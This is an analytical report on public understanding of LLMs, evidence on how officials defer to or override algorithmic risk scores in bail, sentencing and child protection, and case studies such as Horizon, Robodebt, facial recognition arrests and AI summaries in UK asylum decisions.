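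People can know about hallucination without knowing how chatbots work. Since 51% of the sample understood the term and only 28% chose word prediction, at least 23% knew that chatbots make things up but misdescribed how they work. That is nearly a third of those who got the mechanism wrong. The published totals do not show how many of that 23% chose the database.

*Bospar survey finds Americans confused about AI & brands* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a lower figure from a later poll, in which only 23% of 1,021 US adults identified a confident wrong answer as a hallucination, while 26% blamed bad data sources. Bad data is sometimes the cause, as it was when Google's AI Overview repeated the April Fool's story about bees, so it seems harsh to count blaming bad data as a wrong answer. Bospar is a public relations agency with a commercial interest in another subject the poll covered, how media coverage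 affects a brand's visibility in AI answers.

Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 LLM users in the United States in January 2025. Of these, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on information from an LLM, and 33% felt they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers. The margin of error was 5.1 points for questions put to the whole sample and up to 7.5 points for those put to half of it.

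The 23% is a share of people, so it is a poor measure of how often relying on an LLM goes wrong. If every user had relied on one 200 times, with the same risk each time, a rate of one bad decision in about 765 uses would be enough for 23% of them to have made at least one. The figure also leaves out mistakes people never noticed, which are the ones overreliance is most likely to cause. It has no comparison group either, although people also make bad decisions after reading a website or talking to a friend.

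### How far British adults trust LLMs

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 about how much they trusted different sources of information. Each person rated the sources on two of six topics. These are the shares who trusted each source at least somewhat, for five of the six topics.

| | LLMs | Online search | Experts | Friends and family |
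|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 85% | 97% | 76% |
| Health | 67% | 82% | 97% | 80% |
| Elections | 63% | 79% | 87% | 80% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 48% | 78% | 90% |

The ranking looks sensible. People trusted experts far more than LLMs on law and health, and they trusted LLMs least on relationships, where a chatbot gets only one person's account. "Somewhat" may be about the right amount of trust in a source that is usually correct. Only 24% trusted LLMs "very much" on public services, and 19% on legal matters.

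These levels of trust are probably too high for the UK as a whole. Enock and Margetts matched their sample to the UK population by age, gender and region, but recruited it from an online panel, and 93% had used an LLM. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that put the national figure at 58%, with 35% using one at least weekly. About 68% of their own sample were weekly users, whose odds of trusting LLMs were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other respondents, depending on the topic. Crudely reweighting the sample to 35% weekly users would lower trust in LLMs on public services from 71% to roughly 61%, which is still a majority.

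The same survey found worry as well as trust. Of the respondents, 77% felt enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about their risks, so at least 47% felt both. People can worry about AI's effects on society and still trust its answers to practical questions, such as when their bins are collected.

Enock and Margetts did not ask how LLMs work, so their survey cannot show whether the British share the American belief in a database.

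### "Thinks" and "decides"

Two experiments found little sign that journalists and companies encourage misplaced trust by describing software as if it were a person, though this is a common worry.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of descriptions of invented products, such as two legal advice systems. One description in each pair used human terms and the other avoided them. Asked which system they would trust for their own use, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a difference within the range of chance. People did lean towards the human-like version for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and did so again in a second study that used a different kind of human-like language for those products. This suggests that the type of product mattered more than the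 particular words.

People had to choose one product from each pair, and some said they distrusted both and had picked the one they distrusted less. The experiment therefore compared two descriptions but did not show how much anyone trusted either product.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts and measured people's views before and after reading. Each of the 815 American participants read several pages of articles. Some read about large language models, in a version that said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or one that referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Others read about the recommendation systems that suggest films or products, in one of two similar versions.

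The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no difference on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. For LLMs alone, the results favoured no difference on seven outcomes, were inconclusive on five, and showed weak evidence of an effect on one, which was whether AI will match human teachers.

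A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and afterwards had a clearly lower opinion of AI's effect on society. A single reading session can therefore change people's minds, at least when the content is alarming. The 13 outcomes were opinions on matters such as who is to blame when AI does harm and whether it will replace doctors, but Hou and colleagues did not test whether readers would believe an AI's answer. They suggest that human-like language might have an effect over years of repetition that would not show up in one session.

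Both experiments varied how somebody else described a system. Human-like language from the system itself, such as a chatbot saying "I understand how you feel", is a different case. Lin writes that users change their judgments of accuracy and risk in response to human-like cues in an interface, and cites Inie and colleagues as part of the evidence. But participants in the Inie study only read product descriptions, and the human-like ones were no more popular overall.

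### Whether the belief causes deference

Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it more than they should. This is reasonable, but the percentages he reports do not show whether people who held that belief relied on chatbots more.

In Britain, regular users trusted LLMs much more than other people did. In the United States, regular users were no more likely than the whole sample to believe that LLMs look up answers in a database. If the same is true in Britain, this belief cannot explain why regular users there trust LLMs more than other people do, though it could still explain why some users trust them more than others.

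Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) come closer to linking knowledge with behaviour in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They found that people who understood AI less tended to be more willing to use it, and attributed this to a sense that AI is magical. But willingness to use a chatbot does not imply overreliance, because a willing user may check every answer or use it only for tasks where factual errors matter little. AI literacy also covers much more than the database question. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 Americans, suggests that people can use generative AI competently without being aware of harms in how companies develop it.

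Even a survey that measured both the belief and overreliance could mislead. Suppose an office tests 1,000 officers, half of whom are too busy to attend a course on how LLMs work, and workload alone determines how many wrong summaries an officer accepts. The survey could then show a link between the belief and overreliance even though the belief doesn't cause officers to accept wrong summaries.

| | Officers who believe in retrieval | Wrong summaries they accept | Officers who know the text is generated | Wrong summaries they accept |
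|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 400 | 60% | 100 | 60% |
| Not busy | 100 | 20% | 400 | 20% |
| All | 500 | 52% | 500 | 28% |

Believers accept nearly twice as many wrong summaries overall, but the belief makes no difference among busy officers or among the rest. A researcher who had recorded workload could discover this by comparing officers with similar caseloads, but she could not do the same for a cause she had not measured. Accepting a chatbot's answers might also lead to the belief, if an officer who has done so for a year without trouble comes to think of the chatbot as a reference book.

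The same problem can hide a real effect. If the officers who believed the AI retrieves its answers were mostly older staff who checked everything out of habit, the belief could be making each of them less careful even though the survey showed no difference between the groups. The randomised lesson proposed earlier would avoid both errors.

### Officials and the people they decide about

These surveys polled the general public or LLM users, and none reports separately what officials think their software does. This gap is serious because the officer reading the summary is the person whose belief could change the decision. Enock and Margetts cite evidence that UK public sector workers were already using generative AI widely by 2024.

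Officials might understand generative AI better than the public does. In the Searchlight survey, graduates knew more about hallucination than people without degrees, and white-collar workers knew more than blue-collar and service workers. But most respondents were probably thinking of a public chatbot, while an official may use a tool connected to her employer's case records. The belief that AI looks up answers in a database would be partly true of such a tool, which would make the misconception harder to spot and perhaps easier to acquire. A useful survey of officials would ask about the systems they use at work, including whether a risk score of 0.15 describes the individual claimant or people with similar records.

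The claimant's own beliefs also matter. If she asks a chatbot whether she qualifies for housing benefit and it wrongly says no, she may never apply, and no official would see the error. If she does apply and the office refuses her because of a sentence in a generated summary, she may believe that the software looked up her record. She could then ask the office to correct a record that was already right, or decide that there is no point in disputing what a database shows.

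Online panels are a poor way to measure how common this is. Only 3.9% of Enock and Margetts's sample, or about 78 people, were unemployed and looking for work, and 89% of the sample rated their own digital skills as good or very good. A claimant who struggles with computers is unlikely to have joined such a panel.

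## Studies of risk scores in courts and child protection

Courts and child-protection agencies keep records of what officials decided after seeing a risk score. Unlike most of the experiments, these records cover trained people making real decisions, but they are harder to interpret because an official who agrees with a score may have reached the same view without it.

### Telling deference from agreement

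Suppose the housing office's investigators open a case on 80% of the claimants with high fraud scores. The facts that raised the scores might have led them to investigate anyway. To find out whether the scores affected their decisions, researchers have to estimate what the investigators would have done without the scores.

Researchers can estimate a score's effect by comparing decisions before and after it was introduced. If investigators opened cases on 60% of similar claimants the year before and 80% afterwards, the score might explain the rise, but so might a new manager. Researchers therefore look for a group that the score doesn't cover. If the investigation rate for that group rose by 5 points over the same period, they subtract those 5 points from the 20-point rise and attribute the remaining 15 to the score. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups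 would have changed by the same amount without the score.

Another way is to compare people just above and just below a threshold. If the office flags everyone who scores above 0.50, claimants at 0.49 and 0.51 are almost alike except for the flag, so a sudden jump in investigations at that point is probably due to the flag. This method is called *regression discontinuity*, and researchers can learn little from it about claimants who score 0.05 or 0.95.

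The most convincing method is to show the score in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) used this method to study the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use when deciding whether to release people after arrest. In the chosen cases, the judge received the tool's risk scores and a recommendation. Only one judge took part, so the results may not hold for others.

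### Bail in Kentucky

In Kentucky, an officer of the court adds up points from a checklist, mostly about criminal history, to estimate the risk that an arrested person will miss court or be arrested again. During the period researchers studied, the officer then called a judge, who decided within minutes whether the person had to post money to leave jail. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

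According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. She told the outlet that judges were returning to their previous practices. The effect of a tool also varies from place to place. An opinion article in The Hill contrasts New Jersey, where a risk assessment contributed to a large fall in the number of people held before trial, with Lucas County, Ohio, where the detention rate rose after the county adopted one.

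*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score by studying a Kentucky law that recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, and officers did not change how they calculated it. In about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31% among low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law took effect. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing.

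Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate risk (up to 13 points) and high risk (14 or more). Before the law, those just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. She attributes the extra 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation, a large effect given that only 16% of defendants who scored 14 avoided money bail. After allowing for judges who had not used the risk levels before the law made them compulsory, Albright concludes that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line.

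The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it told them nothing new about the defendant, which suggests that they cared about more than predicting behaviour. Albright's explanation is that it protected them from blame, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that she followed the recommendation. In the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, this protection lowers the judge's own loss from a mistake without changing how likely she thinks a mistake is. She could therefore have this reason to follow the algorithm even if she understood it perfectly.

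It is less clear that the algorithm itself provided the cover. The state legislature had set the cutoff for leniency, and 90% of defendants qualified, although judges had previously released only 32% without money bail. A law that simply urged leniency for people with short criminal records might have had a similar effect. The data also cover less than three months before the law, so the earlier gap of 6.5 points is fairly uncertain.

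Evidence from elections also suggests that judges think about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little.

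### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences in 2002, hoping to keep the lowest-risk 25% of them out of jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a box was ticked on the cover sheet to recommend an alternative punishment. A judge who wanted the score itself had to look through the worksheets.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants just below the risk-score cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and received sentences about 23% shorter, although the two groups posed almost the same risk. Much of the problem comes from reducing the score to a box that is ticked for defendants below the cutoff. A judge who looks only at the box cannot tell whether a defendant scored one point below the cutoff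 or far below it. If people with a ticked box reoffend less on average, it is reasonable for the judge to take the box into account, so the difference in sentencing is not necessarily automation bias.

Judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases when the box was ticked. Overall incarceration of these offenders did not change, because judges became more lenient towards defendants with a tick and harsher towards those without one. Reconvictions did not fall either, and the 2019 paper estimates a rise of about one percentage point. The version Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024 reports no detectable reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety.

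Age explains part of this, because being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more adult incarcerations added only nine. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to do so after the score was introduced. Defendants under 23 still became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones, but Stevenson and Doleac calculate that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

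A judge who does not imprison a 20-year-old with a high risk score may accept that he is likely to reoffend but think prison is the wrong punishment for someone his age. A researcher who counted this as algorithm aversion would wrongly assume that the judge had rejected the prediction.

A separate score for sex offenders had the opposite of its intended effect. It could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, but after courts began using it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency easier to defend. Sex offences made up only 3% of felony convictions, so these estimates rest on far fewer cases than the others. In both parts of the study, prosecutors made some of the decisions attributed to judges, because they negotiate many sentences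 through plea deals.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Judging whether an override was right requires knowing what would have happened without it. But nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have turned up for court, or whether a child taken into care would have been safe at home.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 1,000 defendants. The judge releases 800 of them and overrides the tool to detain the other 200. Of the 800 released, 80 (10%) miss court or are arrested again. The records would be the same in every row of this table.

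| Detained people who would have failed if released | Failures prevented | People detained unnecessarily | The judge's overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 190 | Worse than picking 200 people at random |
| 10% | 20 | 180 | No better than random |
| 40% | 80 | 120 | Much better than random |

Researchers can recover some of the missing information if the court assigns cases to judges at random. Suppose a more lenient judge receives a similar group of 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 99 fail. The extra 100 releases produced 19 extra failures, a rate of 19%, so the stricter judge was probably detaining people riskier than average. This reasoning assumes that the lenient judge released everyone the stricter one would have released, plus 100 more. Researchers also learn nothing from this comparison about the 100 people both judges would detain.

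Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for measuring the quality of overrides when outcomes are missing in this way. They studied bail decisions in one US city, using data that begin in October 2016, according to the NBER's summary. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose whom to override no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

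This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on human reviewers to correct a tool's mistakes, as some laws require. Judges who often override the algorithm may be thinking for themselves without making better decisions. But forbidding overrides would also stop the judges who improve on it. Accuracy is a fairer test here than in Virginia, because bail is mainly meant to ensure that people return to court and do not endanger the public. However, the result comes from one city, and any estimate for people whom judges detained depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

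Missing outcomes also make it hard for judges to learn, much as a lack of feedback did for the students in Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments. A judge finds out when someone she released commits a crime, but never finds out whether someone she detained would have caused trouble. Because she learns only about mistaken releases, the feedback pushes her towards detention whatever the algorithm recommends.

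### The Allegheny fault

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-protection hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the children are to be placed outside their home or reported again. Call workers decide whether to send an investigator, but if the score for placement risk is 18 or above, they need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

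The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, giving the tool incorrect data, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. An agency could hardly introduce such errors deliberately to run this test, because children's safety was at stake. The data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

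The tool clearly influenced which calls workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but among calls that should have had the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They did not follow the displayed score blindly, as shown by these approximate figures for calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Calls that workers sent for investigation | Investigated cases that the agency opened for services |
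|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than 50% |
| Correct or too high | 30% | 15% |

The workers investigated about twice as many of the families whose risk the tool had understated, and so avoided many errors of omission. If they had relied only on the screen, the percentages in the middle column would have been the same. They may not have noticed anything wrong with the score, since a worker who had heard the call and read the family's history could have decided to investigate without giving the score much thought.

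Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They treated these calls differently only when the displayed score was in the highest range. When the screen wrongly showed a mandatory label, they still investigated 57% of the calls, compared with 66% of all calls with the label. Some of those families probably needed a visit because of what the caller had said, so 57% is not a rate of overreliance. But it suggests that the workers protected children from mistakenly low scores better than they protected families from unnecessary investigations.

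De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records, where the correct information remained. The workers had also learned the job before there was a score. Recruits who have never worked without one might do worse. The tool did not show its inputs. If it had, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the inputs and stopped opening the records.

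Most of the scoring errors were small, so the study only mildly tests how people respond to a faulty tool. Even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate, and a worker could have good reasons to depart from it. The figures on services are encouraging, but they cover only the families whom workers chose to investigate. The county did not get comparable information about what happened to the other families.

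### Overrides and race

Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparities in the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding wrong decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether the gap between Black and white children changed after the county adopted the tool, and found no significant change. Both findings can be true, because workers may have cancelled out a disparity that the tool would otherwise have introduced. A narrower gap in investigations does not by itself show that workers chose the right families, because that depends on outcomes that nobody observed.

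Judges' overrides have sometimes widened racial gaps. In an earlier version of her Kentucky paper, Albright (2023) reported that risk-score recommendations increased the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. The abstract of the 2025 version does not mention this result. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges there sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

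The racial gap in release rates can grow even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. For example, judges in two counties might release 30% of defendants before getting a risk-score tool. Judges in the first county might then follow the tool's recommendations and release 70%, while those in the second ignore it.

| | White defendants | Released | Black defendants | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
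| County that follows the tool | 900 | 630 | 100 | 70 |
| County that ignores it | 100 | 30 | 900 | 270 |
| Both | 1,000 | 660 (66%) | 1,000 | 340 (34%) |

Stevenson and Doleac say that regional differences in take-up largely explain the wider gaps that earlier studies found in bail decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found this pattern, but also that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. Getting the second county to use the tool would close the gap in the table but would not stop individual judges from treating people with the same score differently.

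### Hiding the score at random

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five child-protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the software showed them a score from 1 to 20 that estimated each child's risk of removal from home within two years. It hid the score for the rest. The study included 4,681 children and about 170 workers, whereas the study by Imai and colleagues involved a single judge.

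Grimon and Mills used hospital records to avoid much of the missing-outcome problem, because these include a child's visits whether or not anyone has investigated the family. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the workers could see (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, a fall of about 0.03 per child from an average of 0.17, but this result was less certain (p = 0.068). They had chosen the types of visit in advance, but not the way of combining them.

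Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, but they did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. A manager who judged the tool by how often workers agreed with it would have concluded that they were ignoring it, even though children seem to have benefited. The score summarised a family's history but did not use the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that having this summary left the teams freer to discuss what had changed in the family.

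The results on race are less secure. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children in the lower half of the risk range than other children at similar risk. With it, the rates were about the same. But the study included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm between groups of children also appeared to narrow. Earlier versions of the paper reported this narrowing as highly significant, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to an error in how they had used a statistical command. In their February 2026 version, the narrowing is no longer statistically significant.

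Using a simulation, because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide, Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. The estimate points in the opposite direction from the findings on bail judges, perhaps because the Colorado workers knew the current allegation, important information that their algorithm lacked. The workers also decided as a group and had trained on examples in which following the score would have been a mistake.

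### Scores, percentages and generated text

None of these studies measured whether officials understood that a score describes a group of similar people. The format of the scores may have made this harder to understand. Kentucky judges heard "low", "moderate" or "high", and the Virginia worksheets gave only a ranking. The Colorado screen did show percentages, but the teams seem to have discussed only the scores from 1 to 20. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance, so even a 20 was not proof that a child would be removed. Supervisors interviewed at the end did correctly remember that the score only summarised a family's history.

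All these tools give estimates from fixed models, so the results do not transfer directly to generated text. When Allegheny's tool displayed a wrong number, workers could compare it with the call and the family's records. A housing officer may read an LLM's summary instead of the file, and if it describes the sister's £900 as a loan, the mistake looks like a fact of the case. Reliance on summaries would also be harder to study. Researchers can count how often judges reject a recommendation to release someone, but an officer may correct one sentence of a summary, overlook another and leave no record of either.

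## Case reports: computer output taken as fact in decisions about people

After a serious mistake, a court, an inquiry or a journalist sometimes works out what an official saw on the screen, what the official did next and who was harmed. Large sets of bail or child-protection records rarely contain this detail. Four facts matter in each case: what kind of output the computer produced, what the decision-maker took it to be, what checks existed and what happened to the person. The two cases that harmed the most people did not involve generative AI.

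### Horizon

Horizon is the accounting software that the UK Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It recorded every sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the subpostmaster who ran it usually had to make up the difference. The software used simple addition and subtraction and contained no statistical model.

Some of the totals were wrong. In 2015 a screen froze at an outreach branch linked to Dalmellington, in Scotland, while someone was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each extra press of the enter key recorded the delivery again, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A fault like this occurs only in particular conditions, so testing the same transaction on a working terminal would not have revealed it.

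The Post Office treated such shortfalls as missing money, and often as theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over a supposed shortfall of about £74,000. The Court of Appeal cleared her in 2021.

Subpostmasters could ring a helpline, but they could not inspect the data behind Horizon's totals. Staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could inspect the data and alter branch accounts remotely. Defendants therefore had to find a fault in records that the other side held. Jorgensen and colleagues cite Horizon as a case in which the burden of proof over a system's accuracy shifted to the defendants, helped by a legal presumption that computers work properly.

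Trust in computers may explain some of the verdicts, since jurors may well have taken Horizon's figures as a record of what ought to have been in the till. It does not explain the Post Office's decision to withhold evidence, which is much harder to call an innocent mistake. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to disclose them. In 2013 one of the Post Office's own lawyers had advised that a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence for the prosecution knew about bugs and had not mentioned them.

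### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year. If that figure did not match what the person had reported at the time, and they did not produce payslips or bank statements to explain the difference, the government claimed a debt.

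An invented example shows the flaw. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. In the other half she earns nothing and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. The program spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she had no work. That income would have reduced her benefit by A$450 a fortnight, so over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,850. Although the tax record and the arithmetic are correct, she owes nothing, because she had no income in the fortnights when she claimed the benefit.

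Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do that work, and some had to look for payslips that were years old. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard evidence linking the debts to suicides.

Parasuraman and Riley's term *abuse*, which means automating a task without regard for the people affected, fits this case better than *misuse*. Automation bias would be an odd label, because in many cases no official looked at the output before the letter went out. The scheme's designers knew that it used averages. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation, and ministers wanted the savings.

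### Arrests after a facial recognition search

When police search for a face, the software converts the picture into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for photographs in a database and ranks the photographs by similarity. One photograph is always the most similar, even if the person on the CCTV footage has never been in the database. But a threshold can remove the weakest candidates.

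Searching a larger database produces more false matches. Even if the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs for someone who is not among them would produce about ten matches, all of innocent people.

Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that authorities accept a certain level of risk from statistical systems but present the results as definite. He said people who lose a benefit or are stopped by the police hear "we know this is happening" when the system only supports "we think".

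The case of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how police can come to treat a possible facial recognition match as a suspect. Police investigating a theft of watches ran a search on a face from the shop's security footage. Williams's old driving-licence photograph came back as the ninth most likely match, according to the civil liberties lawyers who later represented him. A security contractor who had seen only the footage, not the theft, then picked him out of six photographs. Officers arrested him in front of his family in January 2020, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. The sheet reporting the match carried a printed warning that it was an investigative lead and not a positive identification.

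In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up in which the victim chose him. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and that his phone had been about 12 miles from the scene of the incident. He spent more than two days in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

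Local reporters found that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used facial recognition to link Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, to a bank fraud. A detective had then compared the footage with her licence and social media photographs and thought she matched. She was in jail from July 2025 until Christmas Eve. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

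In January 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. He was in custody for nearly ten hours, according to the Guardian. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual comparison after software produced a match.

In all four cases, someone looked at the pictures after the software had matched them. This is a weaker check than it seems, because the software had searched thousands or millions of faces for one that resembled the suspect. A witness or detective who then sees the resemblance is largely repeating the software's comparison, much as a second run of an LLM repeats the errors of the first. Other kinds of evidence, such as height, phone records or bank statements, would have been a better test. Checking them would also have taken little effort compared with what Lipps lost.

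It is uncertain whether the officers misunderstood the software. Police forces routinely describe a match as a lead, and in Detroit the warning was printed on the page. A detective could fully understand a similarity ranking and still arrest the wrong man because the face looked plausible, there was a witness, and many other cases were waiting.

### Two asylum tools in Britain

The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its caseworkers now have two tools that generate text. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses transcripts of claimants' interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-style assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (Open Rights Group, October 2026) reports that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o through a Microsoft service. *The Home Office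 Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) adds that no published government document names the model.

Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. It based its findings on ministers' answers to MPs, two ministerial letters and six freedom of information responses. Officials still make every decision, and neither tool recommends whether to grant asylum.

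The group emphasises that the tools generate new text instead of retrieving existing text. This describes the interview summaries well, but the policy tool retrieves documents before it summarises them.

#### What the pilot tested

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots that ran between May and December 2024. Caseworkers who used the interview summary tool reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, which works out to roughly 49 minutes instead of 72. Caseworkers who used the policy tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

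Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation then compared a sample of decisions from each group, found similar quality and concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse.

That conclusion applies to summaries that specialists had already screened. They had removed the outputs they knew to be wrong, so the pilot could not measure overreliance. The evaluation also does not give the number of decisions sampled. If it was 50 from each group, a difference of nearly 20 percentage points could have arisen by chance.

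The Home Office explored over-reliance only by asking people about it. It interviewed 11 users of the summary tool, and none felt that a summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. They may have been right, but students in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed an assistant even after noticing its errors.

Of the 26 users whose survey answers counted, 77% said that a summary helped them to understand the case quickly, 42% thought that it contained the right amount of information, and 23%, which appears to be six caseworkers, were not fully confident in it. Foxglove, another campaign group, cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of those who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. The published evaluation does not include that figure.

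Some users also complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simpler. With a page number, a user can check a statement by reading one page instead of searching through 50. The policy tool did give references, and users said it supplied enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

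#### What ministers told Parliament

On 20 April 2026 Alex Norris, then the responsible Home Office minister, answered an MP's question about error rates by repeating the pilot's 9% and 23% figures, which were by then more than a year old (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The interview tool became operational a week later.

In another reply, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. He also said that they could not decide a claim using the tool alone. If caseworkers do read everything, a faulty summary should do limited harm, because they will also see what the claimant actually said.

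Illingworth, by contrast, writes that the summary is what the decision-maker "actually reads". Neither a rule nor a critic's description can establish what caseworkers do when they are tired or busy. A caseworker may save the 23 minutes because a good summary helps her find her way through a transcript she still reads in full, or because she reads less of it. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages caseworkers open and for how long.

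#### What happened after the launch

Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked 203 interview summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed a first assessment and that 30 of 56 summaries examined at a second stage also failed.

It is unclear how the two stages relate. Illingworth counts 139 passes and 45 failures at the first stage, which leaves 19 summaries with neither result. Open Rights Group gives the shares not fit for use as 22% at the first stage and 15% at the second, and the 15% is evidently 30 out of 203. If the second stage re-examined doubtful summaries, 15% may be the better estimate. If those 30 were in addition to the 45 that failed at first, the total would be 37%.

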